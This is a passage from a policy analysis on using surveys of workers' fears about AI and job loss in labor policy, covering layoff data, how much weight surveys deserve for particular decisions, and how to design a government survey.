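| Current Population Survey (Hartley and colleagues) | November 2025 | Workers becoming unemployed, by occupation | People never hired |
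| Lightcast postings (Hartley and colleagues) | February 2025 | Advertised vacancies | Whether anyone got the job, and their age |
| AI-attributed layoffs (Lichtenberg) | October 2026 | Cuts that companies publicly blame on AI | Hiring freezes, and jobs left empty when people leave |

### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

Employers may not give the true cause of job cuts, because they have reasons both to blame AI and to avoid mentioning it. Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much in five months, so the count does not reliably track it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the count rose sharply again in November, bringing the total for the year to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts.

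Investors may see a company as efficient if it blames layoffs on AI, but as weak if it blames falling sales. Companies also cut some jobs to pay for AI, without AI taking over the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI even if AI was not replacing the jobs themselves. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for new data centers could truthfully cite AI, but a survey of those workers might find nobody whose tasks AI now does.

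New York's experience suggests that employers may disclose little about automation when a government asks. State law requires companies planning mass layoffs to notify the Department of Labor. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and any employer that ticks the box must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. The filers included Amazon, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026), yet Hartley and colleagues list Amazon among the large firms that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025.

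If automation had contributed to layoffs at one in 20 of the 160 companies and all had answered honestly, about eight would have ticked the box. The chance of none ticking it would be less than one in 3,000 (0.95¹⁶⁰). Even if the true share were one in 50, the chance would be only about 4%. So either automation plays almost no part in New York's mass layoffs, or employers that could tick the box don't. The second seems more likely, because many companies publicly blame AI for layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

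An analyst should therefore not cite either the zero or the 142,393 as proof of whether workers' fears are justified. Other states may get better answers. Connecticut's rules on AI in layoff notices took effect in October 2026. California's begin in July 2027 and will require the state to publish a quarterly summary of job losses due to technology, Giella reports. But California's law leaves the penalties for breaking the notice rules unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce, and in August its supporters were urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

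### Did workers see the youth hiring slump coming?

The payroll data give some support to the idea that workers noticed the threat before economists did. Younger workers are more afraid than older ones that technology will make their job obsolete, and their employment has fallen behind. Experience with AI also seems to inform the fear. Hartley and colleagues found that every additional ten hours a week of AI use at work went with a forecast 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. Workers who feared more than the typical user were also more likely to use AI for programming and technology design, while those who feared less were more likely to use it for writing. Workers who see AI do the central part of their job may learn something that takes years to show up in the statistics.

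But the timing doesn't fit well. The Boston Fed found that 5% of workers were worried about losing their job to AI in December 2024 and 10% a year later. The payroll gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, before the second survey. Gallup's longer series barely changed while the gap was opening, going from 22% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, and then rose to 27% in 2026. On this evidence, fear rose after hiring had weakened. Workers may have been reacting to the same news stories and graduate job searches as everyone else.

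Fear was also widespread among groups with no large shortfall in employment. Hartley and colleagues' respondents in less exposed occupations still put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 16%. Gallup found that more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 worried about obsolescence, but in the payroll records the large shortfall is confined to those aged 22 to 25. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. An official who relied on how widespread the fear was would have expected trouble for nearly everyone under 45, but would have been right only about the youngest workers.

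Most workers in these surveys were also judging whether they would lose the job they had, while employers were cutting back on hiring people who did not yet have one. A question about losing "your job" would not apply to a 23-year-old who is still looking for work.

Workers' fears of losing their jobs matter even if they turn out to be wrong, because people who expect a layoff change how they spend money and look for work, according to research cited by Hartley and colleagues. But workers' predictions of layoffs are weaker evidence about the labor market than their reports of whether their teams have hired any beginners this year.

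## Decide how much the survey should count in each decision

The analyst has to judge a survey's weight as evidence separately from its democratic weight, because their relative importance varies by decision. A rule requiring employers to give workers notice depends mainly on what workers want, while a budget for income support depends mainly on how many people will lose their jobs.

### Why workers' wishes should count

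Workers live with the consequences of how employers use AI. If scheduling software assigns a nurse six night shifts in a row, the nurse has to work them. Governments usually listen to the people a rule affects most without first testing whether they are good at predicting. This is a reason to give the survey democratic weight even if every prediction in it is wrong.

Workers also know their own tasks in detail. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026), one nurse rated interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording vital signs as less meaningful. An economist who studies whole occupations would miss that difference. But this is an argument for giving workers' answers weight as evidence, so it fails on subjects they lack knowledge of, such as their employer's hiring plans.

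Finally, rules about work depend on workers' cooperation. A law can require a person to review every automated warning, but a reviewer who thinks this is pointless may approve every warning without reading it. The European Parliament's 2025 resolution on algorithmic management states that regular consultation makes people significantly more willing to accept new technology, but it cites no study. The claim is plausible, though it supports consulting workers, which involves more than surveying them.

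### Why they might count for less

Many people answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse showed this in a 1964 essay that used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If everyone without a steady opinion was guessing, about 30% of people had one, since that 30% plus half of the remaining 70% makes 65%. Converse later called the other people's answers "nonattitudes."

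Pollsters can also change people's answers by changing the wording, as experiments on AI questions have found. If a government gives a survey a great deal of weight, whoever wrote the questions gains a great deal of influence over the decision.

The hardest objection to answer is that workers are not the only people affected. People with jobs have an interest in keeping them, and rules that protect those jobs can hurt job seekers and customers. As it stood in May, the California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026) would have required employers to let workers displaced by technology bid first for other positions in the company. That would have helped the displaced workers at the expense of outside applicants, whom a survey of employees would not reach. The argument that people should have a say in what affects them applies to those applicants too.

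### How well the objections hold up

In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro answered Converse by studying the public as a whole. They compared more than 1,000 policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in the same words over about 50 years. For more than half of the questions, the overall result had not changed significantly. Individuals may waver, but people who guess at random split about evenly, so their answers largely cancel out:

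Reported support = s × p + (1 − s) × 0.5

Here s is the share of people with a real opinion, and p is the share of those people who favor the rule. If 60% have a real opinion, 70% of them favor the rule, and everyone else guesses at random, a poll will show 62% in favor. Random guessing makes the majority look smaller but does not turn it into a minority.

This defense fails if the guessers tend to give the same answer. Suppose that 40% of respondents are guessing, and that 80% of them agree with any statement they see. A rule that only 40% of people with real opinions favor would then get 56% support (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8).

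A recent experiment shows both effects. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They publicly recorded their hypotheses in advance. Each respondent chose between nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

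Many respondents were careless. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and respondents chose the first proposal 56% of the time. Because the proposals' contents varied at random, this habit could not favor any policy. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, and this preference was slightly stronger among those who passed the attention check. We would expect this from Page and Shapiro's argument if careless answers are mostly noise.

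The preference for government over technology firms was less solid. It averaged three points, but it was four points larger when a topic came second than when it came first, and three points larger when it came third. This implies a preference of only about half a point when the topic came first. The same respondents therefore had a firm view on safety and a much weaker one on who should write the rules, so analysts should judge each finding separately instead of trusting or dismissing a whole survey.

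Governments should also survey job seekers and customers, because better-worded questions cannot resolve the conflict between workers and other people. They should give workers' wishes less weight when other people bear more of the burden.

Tahaei and colleagues make the opposite objection, that surveys give people too little influence. They cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which places attitude surveys on the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation." They consider surveys a legitimate step but not a sufficient one, and warn of "participation washing," in which an organization uses research to appear to have involved the public. In 38 of the 44 papers they reviewed, researchers had not obtained participants' feedback on the survey's design.

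A union negotiator can ask follow-up questions, trade one demand for another and reject a bad offer, but a survey respondent can only pick from the answers provided. A government should not claim to have consulted workers just because it read a poll. However, only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and a good survey also covers the rest.

### Four grades

The grades below are for a survey with a sound sample and a fair question. A weaker survey deserves a lower grade.

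- **Decisive:** the result should settle the question unless someone shows a high cost to other people.
- **Substantial:** the result can tip the choice between two reasonable options.
- **Supporting:** the result adds to a case that rests mainly on other evidence.
- **Negligible:** the official should make the same decision whatever the survey found.

The grade depends mostly on whether the decision turns on something workers know best and on how much of the cost falls on others.

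### Whether to require notice and consultation

A survey can be decisive on whether employers should have to tell workers about new AI systems and consult them. Such a rule is meant to give workers information and a voice, so there is little reason to have it if they want neither. The burden on others is usually small, although consultation can delay a useful system. The survey is only supporting evidence on which systems the rule should cover and how much notice employers should give, because those details depend on what compliance costs.

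The European Parliament used survey results in roughly this way. Its resolution cites the 77% of Europeans who support involving workers in the design and adaptation of technology, and the more than 80% who support rules to protect workers' privacy. It also cites a finding that only 18% of people in work had received a detailed explanation of their employer's digital technologies, including the drawbacks and their rights. Parliament recommended a law that would require employers to inform workers in writing, and to consult them about new or updated systems that directly affect matters such as pay, evaluation or working time. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions.

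The figures can support the principle. The 77% would still be a majority if it were ten points lower, and the 18% comes from workers reporting their own experience. However, the 77% describes Europeans in general, and Parliament gave no source for it, though it credited several other figures to Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. None of the figures shows that people want to be consulted on software updates. Parliament acknowledged that workers' views on bringing these systems into the workplace are "largely unexplored."

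Parliament also used the same survey less convincingly. It took the 62% of Europeans who view robots and AI at work positively as a sign of "growing openness to innovation," but a single figure cannot show growth. It cited the 66% who expect robots and AI to eliminate more jobs than they create, and elsewhere cited a World Economic Forum estimate that AI will add a net 78 million jobs by 2030. These forecasts conflict, but the recommendations on notice and consultation do not depend on either.

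Survey majorities did not lead the European Commission to commit quickly to a new law. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), the Commission welcomed the resolution's aims after discussing it in March 2026 but proposed no legislation in its reply.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decision systems, which are programs that produce scores, rankings or recommendations to help managers decide. Newsom agreed that such systems could harm workers but objected to the bill's scope, citing "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even innocuous tools. A poll showing 90% support for transparency would not have resolved this objection, because workers who want to know about software that can get them fired may not care about software that books meeting rooms.

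### Limits on AI monitoring and automated management

A survey should count heavily in setting these limits. Workers know best how it feels to be watched by software, and they notice mistakes that managers may miss. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an official analysis of the California bill that followed SB 7, describes cameras in delivery vans that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, causing some drivers to lose bonuses.

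The survey should not be decisive, because people other than workers also have a stake. For example, a camera that detects a sleepy truck driver also protects other road users. Some limits should not depend on majority opinion. SB 947 bars employers from using these systems to infer certain protected characteristics of workers. Pregnant workers would need that protection just as much if a survey found that most workers did not mind software that guesses who is pregnant.

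Lundgren and Tallberg's workplace results support stricter rules in general. People chose between two proposals at a time. The proposals had different aims in about 57% of pairs, and in those pairs people chose the one that put safety first about 61% of the time. Unlike most polls, the experiment made people trade one goal off against the other and told them about AI's benefits as well as its risks.

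The results give little evidence of respondents' views on any particular limit. The proposals' stated aim was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms," and respondents could take "harms" to mean injuries, surveillance or job loss. Respondents always chose between two regulations, so they could not choose to have none. They showed no clear preference between governments and technology firms to write workplace rules. The experiment did not offer employers or unions as options, although they write many of the rules at work.

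The experiment covered all adults, not only workers. It found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety about 8.5 points less strongly than people with none of these advantages. A survey of mostly managers could therefore underestimate how much protection ordinary workers want.

The committee's analysis of SB 947 cites only one survey, and it is not of workers. It appears in a letter from the bill's supporters, who reported that 60% of managers use AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs, and that 20% of those managers, or 12% of all managers, let AI make the final decision without human input.

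Managers are the right people to ask because they know how they make decisions. But the letter, as the committee quoted it, does not give the survey's sample or question wording, and the figures came from ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write résumés. The figures are reasonable evidence that the practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is. A legislature can ban a practice it considers unacceptable in any workplace without an exact figure.

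Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, as part of a package of AI laws. In the governor's announcement, reprinted in Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the president of the state's union federation, which had sponsored the bill, said workers across California had demanded regulation. The federation's claim to speak for workers has some democratic weight because it represents its members, but it is not evidence of what nonmembers want.

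### Which tasks to automate first

Governments make this decision as employers, and they influence it when they fund research. A survey of the workers who do the tasks should carry substantial weight, as long as the government also checks whether AI can do the tasks well and who else depends on them.

The most detailed evidence comes from WORKBank, a Stanford database that accompanies *Future of Work with AI Agents*. It covers 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, whom the researchers recruited between January and May 2025 through Prolific, the freelance marketplace Upwork and LinkedIn. After a short spoken interview about their work, the workers rated only tasks they knew. Before rating a task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if the system could do all of it, from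 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, which the researchers counted as a positive attitude toward automation. This is a share of tasks, not of workers, and a rating of 3 meant "moderately." Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less, so workers rarely agreed on a strong view either way. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

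The average for any single task is uncertain. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings before they dropped occupations with fewer than ten participants, so there were at most about eight ratings per task. If ratings of the same task have a standard deviation of 1.2, a plausible figure for a five-point scale, the margin of error for one task is about 0.8 points (1.96 × 1.2 ÷ √8). A task that averaged 3.3 could easily fall below 3 in a larger sample. An official should not use the database to choose between two tasks with similar scores.

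The survey is more useful for identifying the kinds of task workers want to hand over. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or worried about losing. For 69% of ratings of 3 or more, they said automation would free up time for more valuable work. Ghia and colleagues found a similar pattern when 202 American workers rated 171 tasks. For each standard deviation increase in how pointless a task felt, the desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on the same five-point scale.

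WORKBank leaves out a lot:

- **Physical work.** The researchers included only tasks that people can do on a computer, so the 46.1% does not describe the work of cleaners or electricians.
- **Most computer-based occupations.** The database covers 104 of the 287 that the researchers identified.
- **New tasks.** The list came from an existing government database, so it lacks work that AI has created, such as checking its output.
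- **Other people's interests.** The researchers did not ask customers, employers or job seekers.
- **Recent AI.** Workers may answer differently now that they have used more capable agents.

The researchers also asked 52 AI experts how well AI could do each task. The correlation between workers' wishes and the experts' ratings was only 0.17, so wishes alone are a poor guide to what will work. The experts' ratings are probably more out of date than the workers' wishes, because AI has improved so much since early 2025.

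On their own, employers and developers may not start with the tasks that workers most want to give up. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 202 workers, people associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. The researchers extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by having language models imitate workers, so the evidence for most of those tasks is indirect. Still, the finding is a good reason for a public employer to ask its staff before choosing what to automate.

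Tasks that workers find pointless may matter to other people. Ghia and colleagues report that processing loan applications was among the tasks that felt least meaningful, and they caution that such tasks can serve compliance or accountability. Suppose 70% of the 200 clerks in a benefits office want to keep processing claims by hand, but a reliable AI system would cut the wait from ten days to four. Keeping the old process would satisfy 140 clerks and make every claimant wait six more days. The clerks' wishes should influence which parts of the process they keep, but should not determine whether claimants wait longer.

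### The content and targeting of training

Surveys can play a supporting role in decisions about training. The European Parliament cited figures from Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, to argue for more training. Forty-two percent of workers said they needed to improve their AI skills, but only 15% had taken part in relevant training in 2023. Even if everyone who trained was among the 42%, that leaves 27% of workers who said they needed to improve but received no relevant training that year.

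This is good evidence of unmet demand, but it does not show what the courses should teach. People who have never used a tool may not know which skills they lack, and workers cannot easily predict which skills employers will pay for in five years. Job advertisements and what past participants went on to earn are better guides to course content.

Also, if a government funds courses wherever surveys show the most enthusiasm, it may mostly train people who are already confident with computers. Parliament noted that the workers who most need digital training are the least likely to take part in it. Governments should give employment records more weight when choosing whom to train, and those records point to young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI.

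Surveys are most useful for finding out why people don't train. Workers know whether the problem is the fee, the timing or a manager who will not give them the afternoon off, and these facts may not appear in any record.

### The size and timing of income support

A survey of workers' fears should have almost no influence on how much income support a government budgets or when payments begin, because workers' forecasts are too far from the employment records. Suppose a government sets aside $10,000 for each American worker who will lose a job to AI over two years. It would need about $320 billion if it relied on workers' average forecast of one in five, but about $1.2 billion if it relied on the average pace of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. The layoff count is also flawed, but its flaws don't justify moving the budget toward the survey figure.

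Surveys are also a poor guide to when payments should start. Payments triggered by the rise in job fears that the Boston Fed recorded during 2025 would have come too late for young people, whose hiring had already weakened. Weekly unemployment claims would make a better trigger, despite their gaps.

Workers' wishes carry democratic weight on whether generous support should exist, but taxpayers fund it and anyone might need it, so a poll of all adults is more relevant than a poll of employees. Interviews with people who have lost jobs can help governments design the support, because those people know how long their savings lasted and which forms they could not complete.

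### Grading the 67% finding

In Groundwork Collaborative's poll, 67% of the American workforce expected AI to make the worker experience worse. The sample was sound, so the finding's weaknesses are mostly in the question, which gave no time frame and combined job losses with pressure to be more productive in its "worse" option.

| Decision | A sound survey | The 67% finding | Reason for the second grade |
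|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | Decisive on the principle, supporting on the scope | Supporting | Notice could help both those who expect job losses and those who expect more pressure, but Ipsos did not ask whether they wanted it |
| Limits on monitoring and automated management | Substantial | Negligible | Someone who expected only job losses would have chosen "worse" too, and limits on monitoring would not help with that |
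| Which tasks to automate first | Substantial | Negligible | The question did not mention any task |
| Content and targeting of training | Supporting | Negligible | Pessimism was similar across education and income groups, so it does not show whom to train or in what |
| Size and timing of income support | Negligible | Negligible | The question did not ask how many jobs would disappear, or when |

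Other answers in the same poll are more useful for some of these decisions. Workers with a high school education were much less likely than college graduates to expect AI to improve their job. That gap is supporting evidence for directing training toward workers without degrees, although it may partly reflect jobs where AI is of little use. An official arguing for a notice rule could accurately say that two-thirds of American workers, when they had to choose, expected AI to make working life worse. The official should add that 30% of those with jobs expected AI to worsen or replace their own job.

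## Commission a survey that can inform policy

When no existing survey is relevant to a decision, a government can pay for its own. Suppose a labor department is considering a rule requiring employers to tell workers before an AI system starts scoring their performance. The department has money for one survey and a year to decide.

### Name the decision first

Before anyone drafts a question, the official should write down what the department will do after each possible result. For the notice rule, the list might read:

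- At least 60% of workers still want the rule after reading that it would delay new software by three months: propose it for all employers.
- Between 45% and 60% want it: propose it for large employers only.
- Less than 45% want it: drop it.

The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance makes it harder for the department to explain away a result it dislikes. If the department would propose the same rule whatever the survey found, it should not pay for the survey.

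The list also keeps the questionnaire short. Answers about general optimism toward AI could not change which option the department chooses, so the official can cut that question. A question about whether employers already tell workers about scoring systems should stay, because a rule requiring this would do little if most employers already do it.

### Include job seekers and people who don't use AI

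In its July 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ipsos asked people without a job whether they were looking for work, then ended the interview. It had screened 1,747 adults to find 1,106 with jobs (Ipsos, 2026). Many of the others were probably retired or studying, but asking the job seekers a few more questions would have cost little.

Job seekers are a small group, so the pollster has to interview more of them than a random sample would include. If they make up 5% of the labor force, a random sample of 4,000 will have only about 200, and their answers will have a margin of error of seven points. Interviewing 600 job seekers and 3,400 people with jobs instead would cut that margin to four points. The pollster then weights the job seekers back to 5% in any figure for the whole workforce. This weighting has a design effect of only about 1.08, so those figures are about as precise as they would be with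 a random sample of 3,700.

The survey should also ask people who avoid AI why they avoid it. WFH Research's *Questions and Responses SWAA August 2026* (2026), the questionnaire for a monthly American survey, gives workers who don't use AI two lists of possible reasons, including an employer's disapproval, doubts about accuracy and a worry that AI could eventually replace some or all of the job.

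### Draw a probability sample large enough to split

The official should ask for a probability sample and its response rate, since even government surveys now get no response from many of the people they select. The Current Population Survey's response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s in 15 years, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics told Congress in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

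The number of interviews depends on the smallest difference the official needs to detect. For a split-ballot experiment, the standard formula is:

People in each half = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected percentage and d is the difference between the two wordings, both written as fractions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the wordings had no effect, the test would wrongly find an effect one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of size d four times in five. Detecting a five-point difference near 50% requires 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people in each half.

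Weighting raises the number of people needed in each half. With a design effect of 1.16, the same as in Groundwork Collaborative's poll, each half would need about 1,820 people. The sample of 4,000 with extra job seekers would have a combined design effect of about 1.25 (1.08 × 1.16), so each half would be equivalent to an unweighted sample of 1,600, which is just enough to meet the requirement before weighting.

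A smaller survey can detect only larger differences. If Epoch AI's 1,103 usable respondents were split in half, the survey could detect differences of about eight points or more. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of five would take four times as many people, or about 6,280 in each half.

The official should also decide in advance which groups need their own results. In an analysis of who pays for workers' AI tools, Epoch AI could use only the 469 people who had used AI for work in the past week, which left between 49 and 207 people in each occupation group. A percentage based on 49 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

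### Match the own-job and economy-wide questions

To show whether workers judge their own risk differently from everyone else's, the two questions need the same deadline and the same unit. The survey could ask:

- What is the percent chance that you will lose your main job within two years, for any reason?
- What is the percent chance that you will lose it within two years because AI does the work?
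- Out of every 100 jobs in the country today, how many will disappear within two years because AI does the work?

The first question reminds people that most job losses have causes other than AI, which should discourage inflated answers to the second. Researchers can then compare the average answers to the second and third questions directly. Job seekers need their own version, such as one about their chance of finding work in their usual occupation within six months.

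WFH Research's questionnaire tests another way to get a probability. It asks everyone in work, "How concerned are you that AI may make your job obsolete?" A random half sees ordinary answers such as "very concerned." The other half sees answers with probabilities attached, so "very concerned" means a chance of more than 50% within five years and "somewhat concerned" means 10% to 50%. Comparing the two halves should show how far the concern workers report differs from a forecast.

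The test displays one set of answers across the page and the other down it, so the layout could cause part of any difference in the results. Someone who sees a 5% risk and is very concerned about it also has no accurate label to choose. A better design would change only one thing between the halves and ask about worry and probability separately.

The most useful experiment on the notice rule would be to describe the rule alone to half the respondents and the rule with its three-month delay to the other half. The cutoffs apply to the second half's answers, and the difference in support between the halves shows how much support depends on leaving out the delay.

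### A questionnaire worth copying, with some repairs

Epoch AI's July questionnaire is a good model for questions about use. It defines "AI service" and "work" at the start, then asks which services people used in the past seven days. A week is short enough to remember, and it excludes someone who tried ChatGPT once last year. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, asks workers whether they "personally use" AI in their work but sets no period, so an occasional user could answer either way.

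Respondents also report how they used the services they ticked. Among people who ticked only Google Gemini, this separates those who just saw an AI summary above their search results from those who opened the app. But the question covers all the ticked services together, so if someone ticked several, their answer does not show how they used each one.

The ten tasks come from the US Department of Labor's occupational database, and workers answer only about the ones that are a regular part of their job, so each percentage covers only people who do that task. For example, Epoch AI found that 57% of workers who design computer systems use AI to do so. A random 10% of people who use AI at work describe their tasks in their own words instead of choosing from the list. That was probably about 47 people, too few for reliable percentages but enough to show whether the list omits something common.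 The pollster also reverses the order of many answer scales so that the same option does not always benefit from being shown first.

One service on the list, Threlma AI, appears to be invented. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which documents the October wave, says that the lists included a fictitious service to identify inattentive respondents, but does not name it. In March and April, Epoch AI used the name Clarity AI for the same purpose. It removed 25 of about 2,000 people from the first wave, most or all of them because of that decoy. Threlma is the better name, because an honest person could mistake Clarity AI for a real product.

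Few people in a good sample choose a decoy answer. Pew Research Center (2020) found that 1% to 2% of people in opt-in panels claimed to use one of two made-up websites, while the share in panels recruited by address rounded to zero. Still, a decoy adds only one line to the survey. The contract should require the pollster to report how many people chose it. Epoch AI first reported in its October documentation that nobody had chosen its decoy, then explained in a December 1 correction that Ipsos removes people who do before it delivers the data.

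A government copying the questionnaire should fix the overlapping answers to one question on how people do each task. The options include both "I do this task myself, without using AI" and "I haven't tried using AI for this task," and someone who has never tried AI could accurately choose either.

The questions on time are harder to fix. Workers report how many hours a week a task takes now and how many it took before they used AI, in bands such as "more than 1 hour but less than 5 hours." A worker who cut a task from four hours to two would give the same answer twice, so some tasks that appear unchanged may have become faster. Narrower bands would help, but people who began using AI two years ago would still have to remember a normal week from before then.

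### Make the fears checkable

Each of Epoch AI's spring waves surveyed a new group of people. If 10% of workers fear for their jobs in two waves, nobody can tell whether they are the same 10%. Interviewing the same people every six or 12 months would show who changed their mind and what had happened to them in between.

Some people will drop out. If three-quarters of the 3,400 workers return each time, about 1,900 will remain after two more rounds. People who lose their jobs may also move house or change their phone number, so the survey could lose the very people it most needs to follow. Official records can fill part of that gap, provided that respondents agreed to it at the start. The procedure could work like this:

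1. The interviewer asks permission to link the answers to wage and unemployment insurance records, and explains which years the link covers, who will see the data and how to withdraw.
2. The pollster sends names and dates of birth, without any answers, to the agency that holds the records.
3. The agency finds the matching records, replaces the names with code numbers and returns the file.
4. Researchers join the answers to the records by code number, so they never see a name.
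5. After two years, they compare each person's forecast with what happened and calculate a Brier score.

Researchers need respondents' permission before linking their survey answers to other data. Ipsos told respondents in July that their answers would "remain anonymous," so researchers cannot link them later without new consent. Asking for consent also introduces bias, since people who distrust their employer or the government may refuse more often. Researchers should therefore compare the answers of people who consented and people who refused.

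The survey and the wage records fill each other's gaps. Most American wage records omit the worker's occupation, but the interviewer can ask for it. Workers may misremember when a job ended, but the records show when the pay stopped. The records do not show why it stopped, so the interviewer should ask next time whether AI took over the person's tasks.

Suppose 60% of the 3,400 workers, or about 2,040, agree. At recent rates of job loss, about 600 of them would lose a job within two years for any reason, enough to test whether worried workers lose their jobs more often than others. If 1% of the 2,040 lost a job to AI, there would be only about 20 cases, too few to learn much about AI. A government that wants to check fears of AI specifically against outcomes would need a much larger sample or a focus on a few exposed occupations.

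The New York Fed has done a simpler version of this check. *Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (Audoly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared expectations from the bank's consumer survey with actual rates from the Current Population Survey. Because the two surveys question different people, the comparison can test whether the average forecast was right, but not whether the people who expected to lose their jobs were the ones who did.

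Linked data can reveal mistakes that an average would hide, as Denmark's linked surveys of AI users also suggest. Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025), in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, combined survey answers from unemployed Austrians with administrative data on layoffs. The job seekers believed that past layoffs predict future ones and preferred firms with fewer layoffs, but they were often wrong about which firms had fewer.

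### Publish everything

Before interviews begin, the contract should set a publication date that the department has no power to delay. On that date the pollster should release the questionnaire, the base of every percentage and the results of every question, including both halves of each experiment, along with the details AAPOR's disclosure rules require.

Publishing individual answers is useful but can compromise respondents' privacy. A file that gives someone's age, state and exact occupation might identify the only funeral director of that age in a small state. In August, Epoch AI removed industry and occupation from the public data file of its March survey, without giving a reason in its changelog. A government could publish broad occupation groups and let approved researchers use the detailed data in a secure system.

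### What agencies already run

Central banks and statistical agencies already ask many workers about AI, so a new survey should not repeat their questions without a reason. In the ECB's survey, the share of workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The survey also asked workers how new technologies would affect their jobs and prospects over five years, and about 41% expected a positive effect while 37% expected none. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes the New York Fed's questions on access to AI tools and training. The European Commission's *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) covers consumers' views on how AI affects productivity, work quality and job security.

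In the United States, the largest new project is a set of AI questions in the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a full 24 hours. Interviews should start in January 2027 and run for two years, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics was still seeking clearance when FedScoop published *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

| Survey | Who answers | What it covers on AI | Timing |
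|---|---|---|---|
| ECB consumer survey | About 20,000 people a month in 11 countries | Use at work, time saved, expected effects | AI results for 2024 to 2026 |
| New York Fed consumer survey | About 1,300 household heads a month | Access and training; job fears in the Boston Fed's questions | Occasional AI questions, most recently reported for late 2025 |
| Census household survey | US households | Use for 11 tasks, time saved | Every two months; AI questions in March 2026 |
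| Census business survey | 1.2 million firms | Use, business functions, changes to work | Every two weeks; extra AI questions from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| American Time Use Survey | US individuals | Use and tasks, linked to a daily diary | Planned for 2027 and 2028 |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | A new group of young Americans, followed for years | AI questions proposed by the Foundation for American Innovation | Interviews begin in 2027 |

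These surveys mostly cover AI use, time saved and expected effects. A department considering a notice rule would learn more by telling workers the cost before asking what they want, and by interviewing enough job seekers to report their answers separately. It should ask only the few questions on use that it needs, and copy the agencies' wording for them so that it can check its sample against theirs.

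### Cost and delay

Official surveys are slow partly because agencies test their methods thoroughly. Budget officials approved the Census Bureau's extra AI questions for businesses on May 29, 2025, on condition that the bureau first finish testing the wording (Census Bureau, *Non-Substantive Change Request*). Firms began answering on November 17, and the data appeared on May 7, 2026, more than 11 months after approval (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The ECB's figure for AI use rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026, so a survey that took as long could be about ten points out of date when published.

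Private surveys can be much faster. Epoch AI published its July results 27 days after the first interview. Its October survey was the first wave of a monthly tracker and ran on an omnibus, a regular poll in which several clients buy questions and share the cost. A government could also buy questions on an omnibus, or add them to an existing public survey, as the Boston Fed did with the New York Fed's.

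But running a survey quickly makes it easier to change its questions too often. Between July and October, Epoch AI cut its scale for days of use from seven options to five, the last being "5 or more days," and replaced separate questions about each subscription with a single question. Epoch AI warned that such changes may affect comparisons. A tracking survey can avoid much of this problem by giving a random half of respondents the old wording and the other half the new wording in the month of the change.

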